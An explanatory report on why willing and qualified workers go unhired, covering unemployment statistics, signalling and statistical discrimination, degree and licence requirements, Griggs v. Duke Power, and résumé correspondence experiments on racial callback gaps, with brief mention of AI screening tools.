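# Why willing and qualified workers are not hired, and whether AI hiring tools change that

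## What does it mean to be willing and able to work but not hired?

Employers turn away many people who want a job and could do it well. This is partly due to factors no single employer controls, chiefly the number of open jobs. The rest is due to screening, which is any step where an employer decides which applicants go forward, such as a degree requirement, a hurried reading of a résumé, a poor interview or a crude computer filter. Employers increasingly leave this work to software, some of the newest of which uses large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and can read, score and write documents. Vendors promise that these tools will find capable people whom recruiters overlook, while critics expect them to repeat recruiters' mistakes on a larger scale.

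Better screening changes who gets hired, but it doesn't increase the number of people hired unless employers who trust their screening more fill vacancies they would otherwise have left open. If 100 people apply for 10 posts and 40 of them could do the work, even a perfect screen would leave 30 capable people without an offer.

### How many people want work and lack it

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives the US government's monthly count of unemployed people, based on a survey of about 60,000 households. People count as unemployed if they had no work in the survey week, were available for work, and had made a specific effort to find a job in the previous four weeks. Those who expect an employer to recall them from a layoff need not have searched. This definition leaves out people who have stopped looking, and it counts anyone who did even a few hours of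 paid work as employed. The Bureau therefore publishes separate counts of people who want a job but are not searching and of part-time workers who want full-time work.

| Group | Who belongs to it | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | No work, available, searched in the past four weeks | 7.1 million (4.1% of the labour force) |
| Long-term unemployed | The unemployed who have been jobless for 27 weeks or more | 2.0 million |
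| Outside the labour force, want a job | Not searching, or not available | 6.0 million |
| Marginally attached | Those among the 6.0 million who are available and searched in the past year | 1.6 million |
| Discouraged | The marginally attached who believe there are no jobs for them | 448,000 |
| Part time for economic reasons | Want full-time work; hours cut, or no full-time job found | 4.8 million |

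The Bureau's broadest measure, U-6, combines the unemployed, marginally attached workers and involuntary part-timers. It was 7.9% in October, nearly double the headline rate, and covered about 13.5 million people. Adding everyone else who wants a job brings the total close to 18 million.

Employers have not rejected all of these people. About 766,000 of the unemployed were on temporary layoff, and 2.2 million had been out of work for less than five weeks, which is an ordinary length for a job search. Of the 4.8 million part-timers, 3.3 million had lost hours because business was slack, and only about 1.3 million had looked for full-time work and found none. The survey also doesn't test whether people could do the jobs they applied for, and it counts the many people who have a job but fail to get a better one as employed. The official figures therefore measure how many people want work or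 more hours, and nobody publishes a count of capable people whom employers rejected.

The long-term unemployed come closest to the people in question, since most of them have searched for half a year or more without success. In October the median spell of unemployment was 11.9 weeks and the mean was 27.1, because most people leave unemployment fairly soon while a minority stay in it for a very long time. In November the US had about 6.9 million unemployed people, 4.0% of the labour force, and about 1.9 million of them were long-term unemployed, according to 每日经济新闻's *美国长期失业人口达190万人 占失业人口28%* (2026), a Chinese business daily's summary of the Bureau's data. That 28% share was the highest since December 2021. The economist Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, warns against reading it as a sign of decline, because short-term unemployment fell over the year and the long-term unemployed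 therefore make up more of a smaller total. That fall is good news about the labour market, but the number of people out of work for 15 weeks or longer has hardly changed. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) found that the long-term share of unemployment was above its pre-pandemic level in most age and education groups, and that the advantage of college graduates was shrinking.

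The unemployment rate can fall even when employers are not hiring more people from outside. In November the rate dropped while payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs. In *A weakening labor market*, published by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, Gould attributes the drop to people leaving the labour force. Berger is more optimistic about the trend and treats the month's contradictory figures as noise. Involuntary part-time work also fell, by 8% on the month and 19% on the year. Laura Ullrich, an economist at the job site Indeed, told Marketplace that employers seemed to be giving existing staff more hours (*The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November*, 2026). She said this is faster and cheaper than hiring, and "it's also somebody you know versus an unknown quantity."

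The European Union's comparable but wider measure, labour market slack, covers the unemployed and three groups that Yanatma (2025), writing for Euronews, describes as hidden unemployment: people available for work but not seeking it, people seeking work but not immediately available, and part-timers who want more hours. Eurostat's *Labour market slack* (2025) put the 2024 total at 26.7 million people, or 11.7% of the extended labour force (the labour force plus the first two of these groups). National figures ranged from 5.0% in Poland to 19.3% in Spain, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus labour market slack below EU average* (2025). The Brussels Times' *EU employment rises to record 76.3% but mixed fortunes persist* put the EU rate for people aged 20 to 64 at 10.9% by early 2026. This is higher than the American 7.9% partly because U-6 leaves out people who have not searched within a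 year and people who cannot start at once.

Of the people unemployed in the EU at the end of 2025, 53.2% were still unemployed in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Millions find jobs as EU labour market shows quarterly churn* (2026). Another 22.9% had a job, and slightly more, 23.9%, had left the labour force because they had stopped looking for work or were no longer available for it.

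### From advert to offer

Hiring usually narrows the pool of candidates in stages, and the first stage comes before anyone applies. Some capable people never see the advert. Others don't apply because they lack one of the listed requirements.

Applications then go into an applicant tracking system, software that stores them and often lets the employer filter or rank them. A filter removes everyone who does not meet a stated requirement, however well they could do the work. A recruiter reads the remaining applications, often quickly, and may pass over a good applicant because of a gap in employment, an unfamiliar former employer or a foreign-sounding name. Some employers next set a test, which can leave out an applicant's relevant skills or fail to support a disabled applicant's equipment. Interviews favour people who talk well about work, but these people do not always do it well. The employer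 then compares the finalists and rejects a capable runner-up because there is only one post.

Modest errors at each hiring step compound. If 100 capable applicants face five steps (filter, résumé review, test, interview, final choice), and each step passes 80% of the capable people who reach it, 80 remain after the first step, then 64, 51, 41 and finally 33. Two-thirds are rejected, although each step rejects only about one in five. This calculation assumes that errors at each step are independent. If the same thing, such as a missing degree, counts against a person at every step, more of the 100 get through, but the same people are rejected repeatedly.

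### Why employers judge by signals

An employer cannot know in advance how well an applicant will work, so it may hire someone who does the job badly or turn away someone who would have done it well (a false rejection). A bad hire wastes wages, training and colleagues' time, and everyone in the office knows who chose that person. After a false rejection, the employer loses the better work it would have had, but nobody sees that loss because the applicant goes elsewhere and leaves no performance record behind. A manager whose reputation depends on visible mistakes therefore has good reason to be too cautious, and loses almost nothing by it when there are many other acceptable applicants.

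Employers also don't see how the people they rejected would have performed, which keeps them from learning whether their hiring requirements work. A firm that has required degrees for ten years has data only on how graduates perform.

So employers go by what they can see. The economist Michael Spence gave the standard account of this in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his simplest example, some workers produce 1 unit of value for the employer and others produce 2. The employer cannot tell them apart but can see how much education each has. Education makes nobody more productive in the example, but each unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers, who find studying easier, one half. Suppose the employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

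- A less productive worker does not bother with education if 2 − *y* is less than 1, so if *y* is above 1.
- A more productive worker does get the education if 2 − *y*/2 is more than 1, so if *y* is below 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly. The employer expects educated workers to produce more, and they continue to do so, even though education did not make them more productive.

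The argument depends on the assumption that the signal costs capable people less. A worker who would produce 2 may have no family money, or may look after a parent, so that education costs her the full 1 per unit. She then faces the same costs and benefits as the less productive workers and makes the same choice. The employer either pays her as if she would produce 1 or does not hire her, and the mistake never appears in its records.

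### Statistical discrimination and prejudice

Employers can also read group membership as a signal. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and the theory goes back to work by Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow in the early 1970s. An employer has a noisy score for an applicant, from a test or an interview, and a belief about the average ability of the applicant's group. The best guess blends them:

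estimated ability = *r* × score + (1 − *r*) × group average

Here *r* is the reliability of the score, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect). Suppose the employer believes that group A averages 60 and group B averages 50, and that *r* is 0.5. If an applicant from each group scores 70, the employer estimates the one from A at 65 and the one from B at 60. With a cut-off of 62, only the applicant from A goes forward.

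This can happen even when the groups have the same average. If both average 55 but the score is less reliable for B (*r* of 0.4, against 0.8 for A), a score of 75 leads to an estimate of 71 for an A applicant and 63 for a B applicant. The less reliable score hurts strong B applicants most because it pulls their estimates furthest down toward the average.

Employers may also discriminate out of prejudice, which Gary Becker modelled in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) as a distaste. The employer would rather not have members of a group around, and will give up some profit to avoid them, even when it knows they are just as good. Better information reduces statistical discrimination, because the group average drops out of the formula as *r* rises towards 1, but it does not reduce distaste. In practice the two motives are hard to separate, because a prejudiced employer may hold false beliefs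 about group averages and mistake them for statistics. The rejected applicant cannot tell which motive led to the rejection, and US law forbids an employer to mark someone down by race or sex for either reason.

The hope for hiring software depends largely on that *r*, because employers with a tool that measured each person better would have less need to guess from the group a person belongs to.

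### The kinds of hiring software

Employers can now buy software for nearly every stage of hiring. The main kinds are these:

- Knock-out filters apply a fixed rule and reject every application that lacks a stated item, such as a degree.
- Models trained on past hires use supervised learning, in which a program works through past cases with known outcomes and then predicts the outcome of new ones.
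- Game-based tests record how applicants play short computer games and turn their reaction times and choices into scores for traits such as attention or appetite for risk.
- Language models read a résumé against a job description and return a score, a ranking or a summary.
- AI interviewers put questions to applicants by voice, video or text and may score the answers; an older relative is the asynchronous interview, in which the applicant records answers to set questions with no interviewer present.

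A trait such as gender can still affect a program's results even when it is withheld from the program. The data may contain a proxy, a feature that reveals or stands in for the trait. For example, the name of a women's college can reveal gender.

### Measuring accuracy and fairness

Researchers use a few standard measures to judge screening by people or software. To detect unequal treatment, they often run a correspondence experiment, in which they send employers matched fictitious applications that differ in one trait, such as the name. They then calculate the callback gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share of applications that get a positive reply. If 10% of one group's applications and 7% of the other's get a positive reply, the gap is 3 percentage points.

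Predictive validity is how closely a screening score tracks later success in the job, usually expressed as a correlation between 0 and 1. A validity of 0.5 would be high for a hiring method, but it still leaves plenty of error. If scores and job performance both follow a bell curve and the employer hires the top-scoring half of applicants, about 67 of every 100 people hired will be from the better-performing half of applicants, compared with 50 if the employer chose at random. The employer will also reject about a third of the applicants in that better half.

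The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If an employer interviews 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants, the rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and the impact ratio for women is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline, a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny, so this employer would have had to interview at least 40 of the women to avoid it. The rule is rough, since interviewing three of ten women and five of ten men also gives 0.6, but chance could easily explain a gap in numbers that small. Ratios also multiply across hiring stages, so two stages at 0.85 each pass the rule separately but together come to 0.72, which is below the threshold.

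A low ratio can arise without anyone meaning to exclude women. A recruiter who throws out applications with female names discriminates intentionally. An employer who requires every warehouse worker to be 180 cm tall may not have thought about gender, but the rule excludes far more women than men. A substantially lower selection rate for a protected group is called adverse impact, whether or not anyone intended it. It can be unlawful in the US if the employer cannot justify the requirement by the needs of the job.

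Accuracy and equal selection rates are separate properties. An employer who drew applicants' names from a hat would, over many draws, have an impact ratio close to 1 and a predictive validity of zero.

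## How do degree and licence requirements exclude people who could do the job?

A credential is a degree, certificate or licence that employers take as evidence of ability or that the law requires. It is the easiest thing to screen on, because an employer can check whether an applicant has it without judging how well she works. An employer who requires a bachelor's degree excludes the roughly 62% of Americans who don't have one (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024, *Skills-Based Hiring*).

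Few people object to requiring degrees and licences for surgeons. The dispute is about degree inflation, where employers ask for a bachelor's degree for jobs in which most current workers don't have one.

### Measuring the degree gap

Fuller and Raman (2017), in *Dismissed by Degrees*, compared 26 million US job adverts from 2015 with the education of people already working in the same occupations. They included only occupations where between 25% and 75% of adverts asked for a degree. For each one they calculated a degree gap, the share of adverts asking for a degree minus the share of current workers who had one. Among supervisors of production workers, 67% of adverts asked for a degree and 16% of supervisors had one, a gap of 51 points. Multiplying that gap by the 603,000 people in the occupation gives about 308,000 jobs "at risk". The total across all the affected occupations was 6.2 million.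 People in these jobs might no longer qualify for the same job at another company, though they were not about to lose the one they had.

A gap does not prove that the requirement is pointless. Many current workers started when degrees were rarer (8% of Americans had one in 1960, against 38% in 2022), and an employer may want new staff to do more than the old staff did. So Fuller and Raman also compared adverts for the same job with and without the requirement. For supervisors of office workers, nine of the ten skills listed were the same. The adverts that asked for a degree offered $65,200 on average, and the others offered $51,100. They treat the difference as a premium for the same work, although some of the better-paid jobs may have been harder in ways that a list of skills doesn't show.

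In a survey of 600 business and human resources leaders, 61% agreed that their company rejects people with the skills and experience to succeed in a middle-skill job because they have no degree. Middle-skill jobs need more than a high school diploma but less than a bachelor's degree. The survey measured opinion and did not count false rejections, but its respondents were the people who reject applicants.

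Employers ask for degrees partly because graduates are available. The share of adverts requiring a degree rose by more than 10 percentage points between 2007 and 2010, when many graduates were unemployed, and fell again as workers became scarcer. The work itself probably didn't become harder and then easier in step with the unemployment rate. Employers in the survey also gave other reasons. Among those that had started hiring graduates for middle-skill jobs, more than half said the work now needed new skills, and a similar share said good applicants without degrees had become hard to find. The skills they found lacking were often specific, such as clear writing or Excel, and people can learn Excel without a four-year degree.

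### The partial reversal

Employers then began to relax their degree requirements. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Emerging Degree Reset* (2022) draws on 51 million adverts from 2017 and from 2019 to early 2021. It leaves out occupations where over 90% of adverts required a degree, since those were unlikely to change. In the rest, degree requirements fell materially between 2017 and 2019 in 46% of middle-skill occupations and 31% of high-skill ones. The share of adverts requiring a degree fell from 62% to 41% for insurance sales agents, but only from 92% to 91% for IT project managers. Employers who dropped the degree tended to list more skills, such as communication and attention to detail, which suggests that they had previously taken the degree as a sign of those skills.

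The researchers called declines that began before the pandemic structural and expected them to last. They were less sure whether declines that began in 2020, when hospitals and other employers were desperate for staff, would last.

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that the share of US adverts on the site requiring at least a bachelor's degree fell from 20.4% to 17.8% in the five years to January 2024. In November 2025 it put the share at 19.3%, up from 16.6% two years earlier on the same method. But that figure depends heavily on which jobs employers are advertising. With the mix of job titles held at its 2019 level, the share fell to a low of 18.5% in March 2024 and had reached only 18.6% by November 2025. The long decline seems to have stopped, but a rise of a tenth of a point is little evidence of a new wave of degree inflation.

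Whether degree requirements are rising or falling also depends on the occupation. BHEF's *Are Bachelor's Degrees Losing Their Importance in Recruiting?* shows that the share of production manager adverts requiring a degree fell from 39% in 2010 to 28% in 2025, while the share in IT, finance and engineering kept rising. In Canada, official data show vacancies shifting away from degree requirements, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Job vacancies requiring degree are shrinking* (2026).

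Many employers prefer graduates even when they don't require a degree, but job adverts show only what they require. In a Lumina Foundation and Gallup survey of 2,500 US employers in August 2026, 80% said they would rather hire someone with a degree even if the job didn't require it (Palmer, 2026, *Employers Say AI Will Make College Degrees More Important*). The survey also found that 48% expected AI to make degrees more important over the next five years, while 26% expected the opposite. Courtney Brown of Lumina said employers particularly valued judgement and communication, which they see as things AI can't do.

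### When employers drop the requirement

Sigelman and colleagues tested whether employers hire different people after they drop degree requirements from their job adverts. They looked for roles, each defined as one occupation at one large employer, where the employer had removed a degree requirement in 2014 or later. They matched about 11,300 of these roles to a database of 65 million career histories to see who was hired for at least a year before and a year after the change. They then compared these roles with similar ones at similar firms.

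In roles that dropped the degree requirement, the share of hires without a degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points. Only 3.6% of roles had dropped it, so the extra hires came to about 97,000 of the 77 million that US employers make in a year, or fewer than 1 in 700. The Burning Glass Institute projected in 2022 that 1.4 million more jobs could open to non-graduates within five years, but at 97,000 a year, hiring that many would take about fourteen years.

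The average conceals large differences between firms, which the researchers sorted into three groups:

| Group | Share of firms | Hiring after the change | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 37% | About 18% more hires without degrees | Walmart, Apple, General Motors |
| In name only | 45% | Little or no change | Bank of America, Amazon, Oracle |
| Backsliders | 18% | Early gains, later lost | Nike, Uber, Delta Air Lines |

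Sorting firms by their hiring results will always make some look like leaders, and a few of those were probably lucky. Still, LinkedIn data reported by Higher Ed Dive show the same gap between adverts and hires. In financial services, paid listings without a degree requirement grew 354% faster than listings with one, but hires of people without degrees grew only 6% faster. *Credential Fluency* (Rao, Weathers and Martin, 2026) studied more than 1,000 large US employers and found that dropping degree requirements raised the share of hires holding a certificate or similar credential by 2 percentage points. That effect is also small, though it measures something different, since graduates hold certificates too.

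Dropping a degree requirement from an advert changes little partly because hiring managers compare candidates with one another, not with the advert, as Sigelman and colleagues point out. If only one finalist has a degree, that person still looks like the safer choice to the manager, who must answer for a bad hire. Testing what the other finalist can do takes time while the post stands empty. The National Governors Association makes the same point about time in *Empowering Progress*, and adds that application systems are still built around degrees, so changing the advert may not change how the software sorts applications. Some firms may also have had little left to change, because those in the "in name only" group already hired somewhat more people without degrees before they rewrote their adverts.

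Where employers did hire people without degrees into these roles, 58% of those hires stayed at least two years, compared with 48% of their graduate colleagues. Pay for those without degrees rose by about 25% on average. Sigelman and colleagues rightly count the retention as a benefit to the employer, but people without degrees may stay because they have fewer places to go if other firms still won't consider them.

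### State governments as a test

Governments are easier to study because they hire on a large scale and announce their policies. Within about two years, 25 US states adopted orders or laws to cut unnecessary degree requirements in public jobs, according to APPAM's *#CelebratePolicyImpact*. Brookings' *States are leading the way in tearing the paper ceiling* reports that Pennsylvania and Virginia removed the degree requirement from 90% of state jobs.

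State and local governments had many degree requirements to remove. According to Brookings, 57% of their employees have a bachelor's degree, compared with 36% in private firms. Teachers explain part of that gap, but Cooper notes in *How states can fight unreasonable college degree requirements* that government workers are also more likely to need a degree than private-sector workers with similar jobs and pay.

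In *Tearing the Paper Ceiling*, Heck, Corcoran de Castillo, Blair and Papia Debroy estimate that the share of state job adverts requiring a degree fell by 2.5 percentage points for each year a state had a policy of reducing degree requirements. Several of the researchers work for Opportunity@Work, which campaigns for these policies, but the finding that adverts changed is not controversial. It is unknown whether hiring changed. Cooper, who favours the reforms, says it is too early to conclude that states have hired more people without degrees. Sigelman and colleagues classed Minnesota among their leaders and Massachusetts among their backsliders.

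### Finding skilled people who have no degree

Opportunity@Work calls these workers STARs, for "skilled through alternative routes". They learned in community college, in the military or, most often, on the job, and they make up over half of the US workforce, according to Brookings' *States are leading the effort to remove degree requirements from government jobs*. Not all of them have the skills for a better job than their current one. *Searching for STARs* (2020), by the Harvard economist Peter Blair and co-authors, proposed a method for estimating how many do.

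They assumed that a person who holds a job has the skills the job needs. A US Labor Department database called O\*NET rates how much each occupation relies on skills such as writing, negotiation and equipment maintenance. Treating the ratings as coordinates, one can calculate how far apart any two occupations are:

skill distance = √[(*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + …]

Here *a*₁ is the first occupation's rating on the first skill and *b*₁ is the second occupation's. Suppose only speaking and negotiation mattered, and customer service scored 4 and 3 on them, sales 4 and 4, and laboratory work 2 and 1. Customer service would be 1 unit from sales and about 2.8 from laboratory work, so a customer service worker would be a plausible candidate for a sales job. Blair and his co-authors then searched each worker's local labour market for better-paid occupations a short distance from the worker's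 own. They concluded that 16 million workers without degrees had the skills for high-wage work, and that 11 million of them were in low-wage or middle-wage jobs.

The 11 million is a count of plausible candidates, since nobody tested them. People in the same occupation differ a great deal, and broad ratings miss specialised knowledge (two jobs can need equal amounts of "reading comprehension" when one involves tax law and the other drug interactions). In a 2021 follow-up, *Skills, Degrees, and Labor Market Inequality*, Blair, Debroy and Heck looked at actual job changes. Workers with and without degrees both tended to move to jobs with similar skill needs, but graduates were much more likely to move into better-paid jobs that demanded more than their last one. This could be because employers give graduates the benefit of the doubt or because graduates have abilities that their previous job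 didn't use, and the method can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What a degree tells an employer

Employers can have good reason to prefer graduates. A degree shows that someone was admitted to college and completed four years of work with deadlines, and the employer pays nothing for this information. When a 22-year-old has no work history, the employer may have little else to judge by. The economists Peter Arcidiacono, Patrick Bayer and Aurel Hizmo found in 2010 that college graduates' pay tracked their scores on an ability test almost from the start of their careers, while high school graduates' pay came to track theirs only over years of work. This suggests that college lets capable people show their ability early, and that those who skip it wait years for employers to notice theirs.

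The defence of degree requirements is weaker when the aim is to predict who will do a given job well. In their 1998 review of 85 years of research on hiring methods, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between years of education and job performance at 0.10. With that correlation, if an employer hired the more educated half of its applicants, about 53 of every 100 hires would come from the better-performing half of applicants, compared with 50 if it hired at random.

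This figure probably understates how informative a degree is about applicants, because the studies cover only people whom employers had already hired. Those hired without a degree usually had other evidence of ability, and the studies leave out applicants who had neither. But an employer choosing among applicants with real experience is, much like the studies, comparing people who have such evidence, and there the degree adds little. Managers' impressions are consistent with this. Fuller and Raman asked them to compare recent graduates with experienced workers without degrees in the same jobs. 49% saw no difference in productivity, 31% thought the graduates were more productive, and 19% thought the experienced workers were.

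A degree works much like the group average in statistical discrimination, so it should count for less as the employer learns more about the person. A fixed degree requirement instead rejects people without one before the employer has learned anything else about them.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

The US Supreme Court considered this question in 1971, in a case about Duke Power's power station at Draper, North Carolina. Until 1965 the company employed Black workers there only in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other operating department. When the company ended that rule, it required a high school diploma from anyone who wanted to transfer out of the labour department. On the day the Civil Rights Act's employment rules took effect, it also began to require new hires outside that department to pass two general aptitude tests. It later let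 existing workers without a diploma transfer by passing the tests instead, but set the pass mark at about the national median for high school graduates.

In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Willie Griggs and twelve other Black employees sued Duke Power over its job requirements. The company argued that the requirements would improve the general quality of its workforce, and the lower courts accepted that it had not adopted them in order to discriminate.

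The Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power without dissent. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that good intentions do not justify a requirement that excludes a protected group and has no demonstrated relation to the job, and that "the touchstone is business necessity." Duke Power had never studied whether its diploma rule or its tests predicted good work. White employees it had hired without diplomas before the rule were still doing their jobs satisfactorily and winning promotions, which was some evidence that the diploma was unnecessary. This resembles a degree gap, but here there was also a record of how workers without diplomas performed.

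The *Griggs* decision established adverse impact as a ground for complaint in US employment law, but it did not abolish credential requirements. A year later a federal appeals court let United Airlines require its pilots to have a college degree, reasoning that an employer needs less proof that a requirement is job-related when a bad hire could kill people. Bryan O'Keefe and Richard Vedder argued in 2008 that *Griggs* even encouraged degree inflation, because employers who feared lawsuits over tests fell back on college degrees, which plaintiffs challenge less often. That may have happened at some firms. But the Court struck down a diploma requirement along with the tests, and the jump in degree requirements after 2007 followed changes in the job market, not in the law.

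### Jobs that require a licence

An employer can drop a degree requirement, but it can't legally hire an unlicensed electrician in a state that licenses electricians. To get a licence, a person usually has to complete set training, pass an exam and pay fees, and may have to repeat some of this after moving to another state. Many states also refuse licences to people with certain criminal convictions. The amount of training required does not always match the danger of the work. Many states require more than 1,000 hours for cosmetologists, several times what they require for emergency medical technicians.

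The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated that 29% of US workers needed a licence in 2008, up from about 5% in the early 1950s. In 2019, Blair and Bobby Chung measured the effect on entry by comparing places on either side of state borders where only one state licensed an occupation. These places have similar economies, so a difference in how many people do the job is probably due to the licence. Blair and Chung found that licensing reduced the number of workers in an occupation by 17% to 27%. Kleiner and Evan Soltas, who also used differences between states, estimated a 29% reduction in a 2023 paper and found that wages were about 15% higher for those who got in.

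These losses are in the licensed occupation, not in employment as a whole, since many of the people licensing keeps out do other work. A trained hairdresser who now stacks shelves because she moved to a state where she isn't licensed is still a false rejection, even though no employer rejected her.

The case for licences is that customers often can't judge the work until it is too late, and that bad work can also harm other people, as when faulty wiring starts a fire that spreads next door. Some historical evidence supports this. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that when US states began licensing midwives in the early twentieth century, deaths of mothers fell by roughly 7%. Tightening existing rules has a poorer record. In 2000, Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of Air Force recruits from states with stricter and looser dental licensing, and found that the stricter states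 had higher prices but no better teeth. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that customers value the better service from licensed workers enough to offset about 80% of the higher prices. After including what workers spend on training, they find a net loss of 12% of the occupation's total value to workers and customers. Their estimate covers only occupations that some states license and others don't, so we can't infer much from it about doctors, whom every state licenses.

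Licences can also help people whom employers would otherwise misjudge. In a 2018 paper on licences as signals, Blair and Chung found smaller wage gaps by race and sex among licensed workers than among unlicensed ones. Black men gained particularly from licences closed to people with felony convictions, probably because some employers assume a Black applicant may have a record, and such a licence shows that he doesn't. But the same rule denies a licence to a man with an old conviction who could do the work safely, so employers never get to consider him.

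## Do employers treat equally qualified applicants alike on paper?

Researchers with survey data know only a few facts about each applicant, such as their degree and experience, while employers read the full application. If one group is hired less often than another with similar degrees and experience, the cause could be discrimination or differences that only employers see. In a correspondence experiment, researchers avoid this problem by writing the applications themselves.

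### How the experiment works

Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), described the best-known experiment of this kind, which they ran in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They worked in four steps:

1. They took résumés that real job seekers had posted online, removed the personal details, and swapped in schools and employers from the other city.
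2. They picked first names that were far more common among Black babies or among white babies in Massachusetts birth records from the 1970s. They then asked people in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name, and dropped the names that people misread.
3. For each newspaper advert they chose four suitable résumés, two stronger and two weaker. They gave Black names to one of each pair, at random, and white names to the others.
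4. They counted the calls and emails inviting each applicant to an interview.

Researchers assigned the names to the résumés at random, so across thousands of applications the two groups were equally qualified, and a large difference in callbacks must come from the names. They can test other traits the same way, by changing a birth year or a line in the cover letter, and some now run the experiment on language models instead of employers.

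Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers 4,870 fictitious résumés. Those with white names got callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. A white applicant therefore had to answer about 10 adverts to get one callback, and a Black applicant about 15. An extra year of experience raised the chance of a callback by only 0.4 points, so a white name helped about as much as eight more years of experience. A real applicant would hardly have noticed the gap, because 83% of the adverts led to no callbacks for any of the fictitious applicants. Employers called back more of the white applicants in 8.4% of adverts and more of the Black applicants in 3.5%.

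Better résumés helped Black applicants less than white applicants. The callback rate for white names rose from 8.5% on the weaker résumés to 10.8% on the stronger ones, while the rate for Black names rose from 6.2% to 6.7%, which could be due to chance. When the researchers sorted the résumés by a statistical prediction instead of their own judgement, Black applicants gained from a better résumé, but still less than white applicants.

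This is easier to explain if employers read less carefully once they see a Black name, so that the rest of the résumé counts for less. If they read every résumé with equal care and blended it with a group average, a stronger résumé would raise their estimates of both groups by the same amount. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) reviews research that gives this explanation some support. In one Eastern European study, hiring managers paid less attention to résumés with Roma-sounding names. In another study, recruiters for software engineering jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé, which leaves little time to correct a first impression.

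These experiments end at the callback because fictitious applicants can't attend interviews. In 2020 the sociologists Lincoln Quillian, John Lee and Mariana Oliver pooled studies that had followed applicants to a job offer. Applicants from the majority group got 53% more callbacks than minority applicants, but 145% more offers. According to IZA World of Labor's review *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, discrimination at the callback stage is only weakly correlated with what happens afterwards. A small gap in callbacks therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap in offers.

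Most experiments also cover only advertised, entry-level jobs, so they miss jobs that people get through friends and former colleagues, and they provide little evidence about senior posts.

A name can also suggest things other than race, such as a poor family background. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relationship. But they used only a handful of names per group, and many Black Americans have names that don't reveal their race, so the gap for distinctive names may not apply to everyone.

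### The experiment on 108 large employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer too few résumés to show whether that particular employer discriminated. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters investigated whether most companies discriminate a little or a few discriminate a lot. They chose 108 companies, nearly all Fortune 500 firms or their subsidiaries, which employed about 15 million people. They aimed to apply for 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different US county, and to send four pairs of applications for each job, with one Black and one white name in each pair. They sent 83,643 applications between 2019 and 2021, with a break early in the pandemic.

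The companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for the other details on the résumés. The researchers used about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex, and found no sign that employers preferred some names over others within either race. This makes it less likely that employers were responding to the social class a name suggests.

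The gap in percentage points is close to what earlier researchers found, but the proportional gap is much smaller. White names got 9% more callbacks in Kline and colleagues' experiment and 50% more in Bertrand and Mullainathan's, mainly because the companies in the newer study contacted a far larger share of all applicants. Kline and colleagues cite an average of 36% across earlier US experiments. Headlines that give only the proportion can therefore make similar gaps look very different.

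The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.67 in the older experiment and 0.92 in the newer one. The newer ratio is well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, even though the experiment shows race changed the outcome. US law forbids treating an applicant worse because of race, however small the resulting gap, and the four-fifths rule is a poor tool for detecting such treatment.

To find out how much companies differ, the researchers had to separate real differences from luck, since even 1,000 applications give only a rough estimate for one company. They used this relationship:

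true variance between companies = variance of the estimated gaps − average squared error of the estimates

The standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is the square root of the result. It was 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. A company's gap in one round of applications also tended to reappear in later rounds and in other states, which would not happen if the differences between companies were due to luck.

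Most of the companies appeared to discriminate mildly against Black applicants, and a few did so heavily. The worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected only about one of those identifications to be wrong. These 23 companies accounted for nearly 40% of the lost contacts. In *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), Kline and colleagues named and graded 97 of the employers. Other researchers have reanalysed the data to study repeated rejection.

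If most of the harm comes from a minority of companies, regulators can target them, and applicants who know which ones they are can partly avoid them. The gaps were larger in car sales and services, restaurants and some kinds of shop, and in sectors where staff deal with customers. They were smaller at more profitable companies, as Becker's theory of costly prejudice predicts, and at federal contractors. They were also much smaller at companies where callbacks came from a few central phone numbers, perhaps because a central personnel office applies the same standards everywhere. These are correlations, so we can't conclude that centralising recruitment would close a company's gap.

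The researchers also compared companies by the outside firm that ran their hiring website. The racial gap varied little from one website provider to another, which suggests that the software was not the main reason some companies discriminated more than others. But the researchers sent the applications before employers began using large language models to screen applicants.

### Other countries and other traits

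IZA World of Labor's review gives worldwide averages from recent correspondence experiments. The penalties are proportional, so a 29% penalty means that an employer who replies positively to 100 majority applicants replies positively to 71 equally qualified minority applicants.

| Applicants | Fewer positive replies than the comparison group |
|---|---|
| With a disability | 41% |
| Less physically attractive | 37% |
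| Older (typically about 50, compared with about 30) | 34% |
| Openly lesbian, gay or bisexual | 30% |
| Ethnic minorities | 29% |
| Women | No general penalty |

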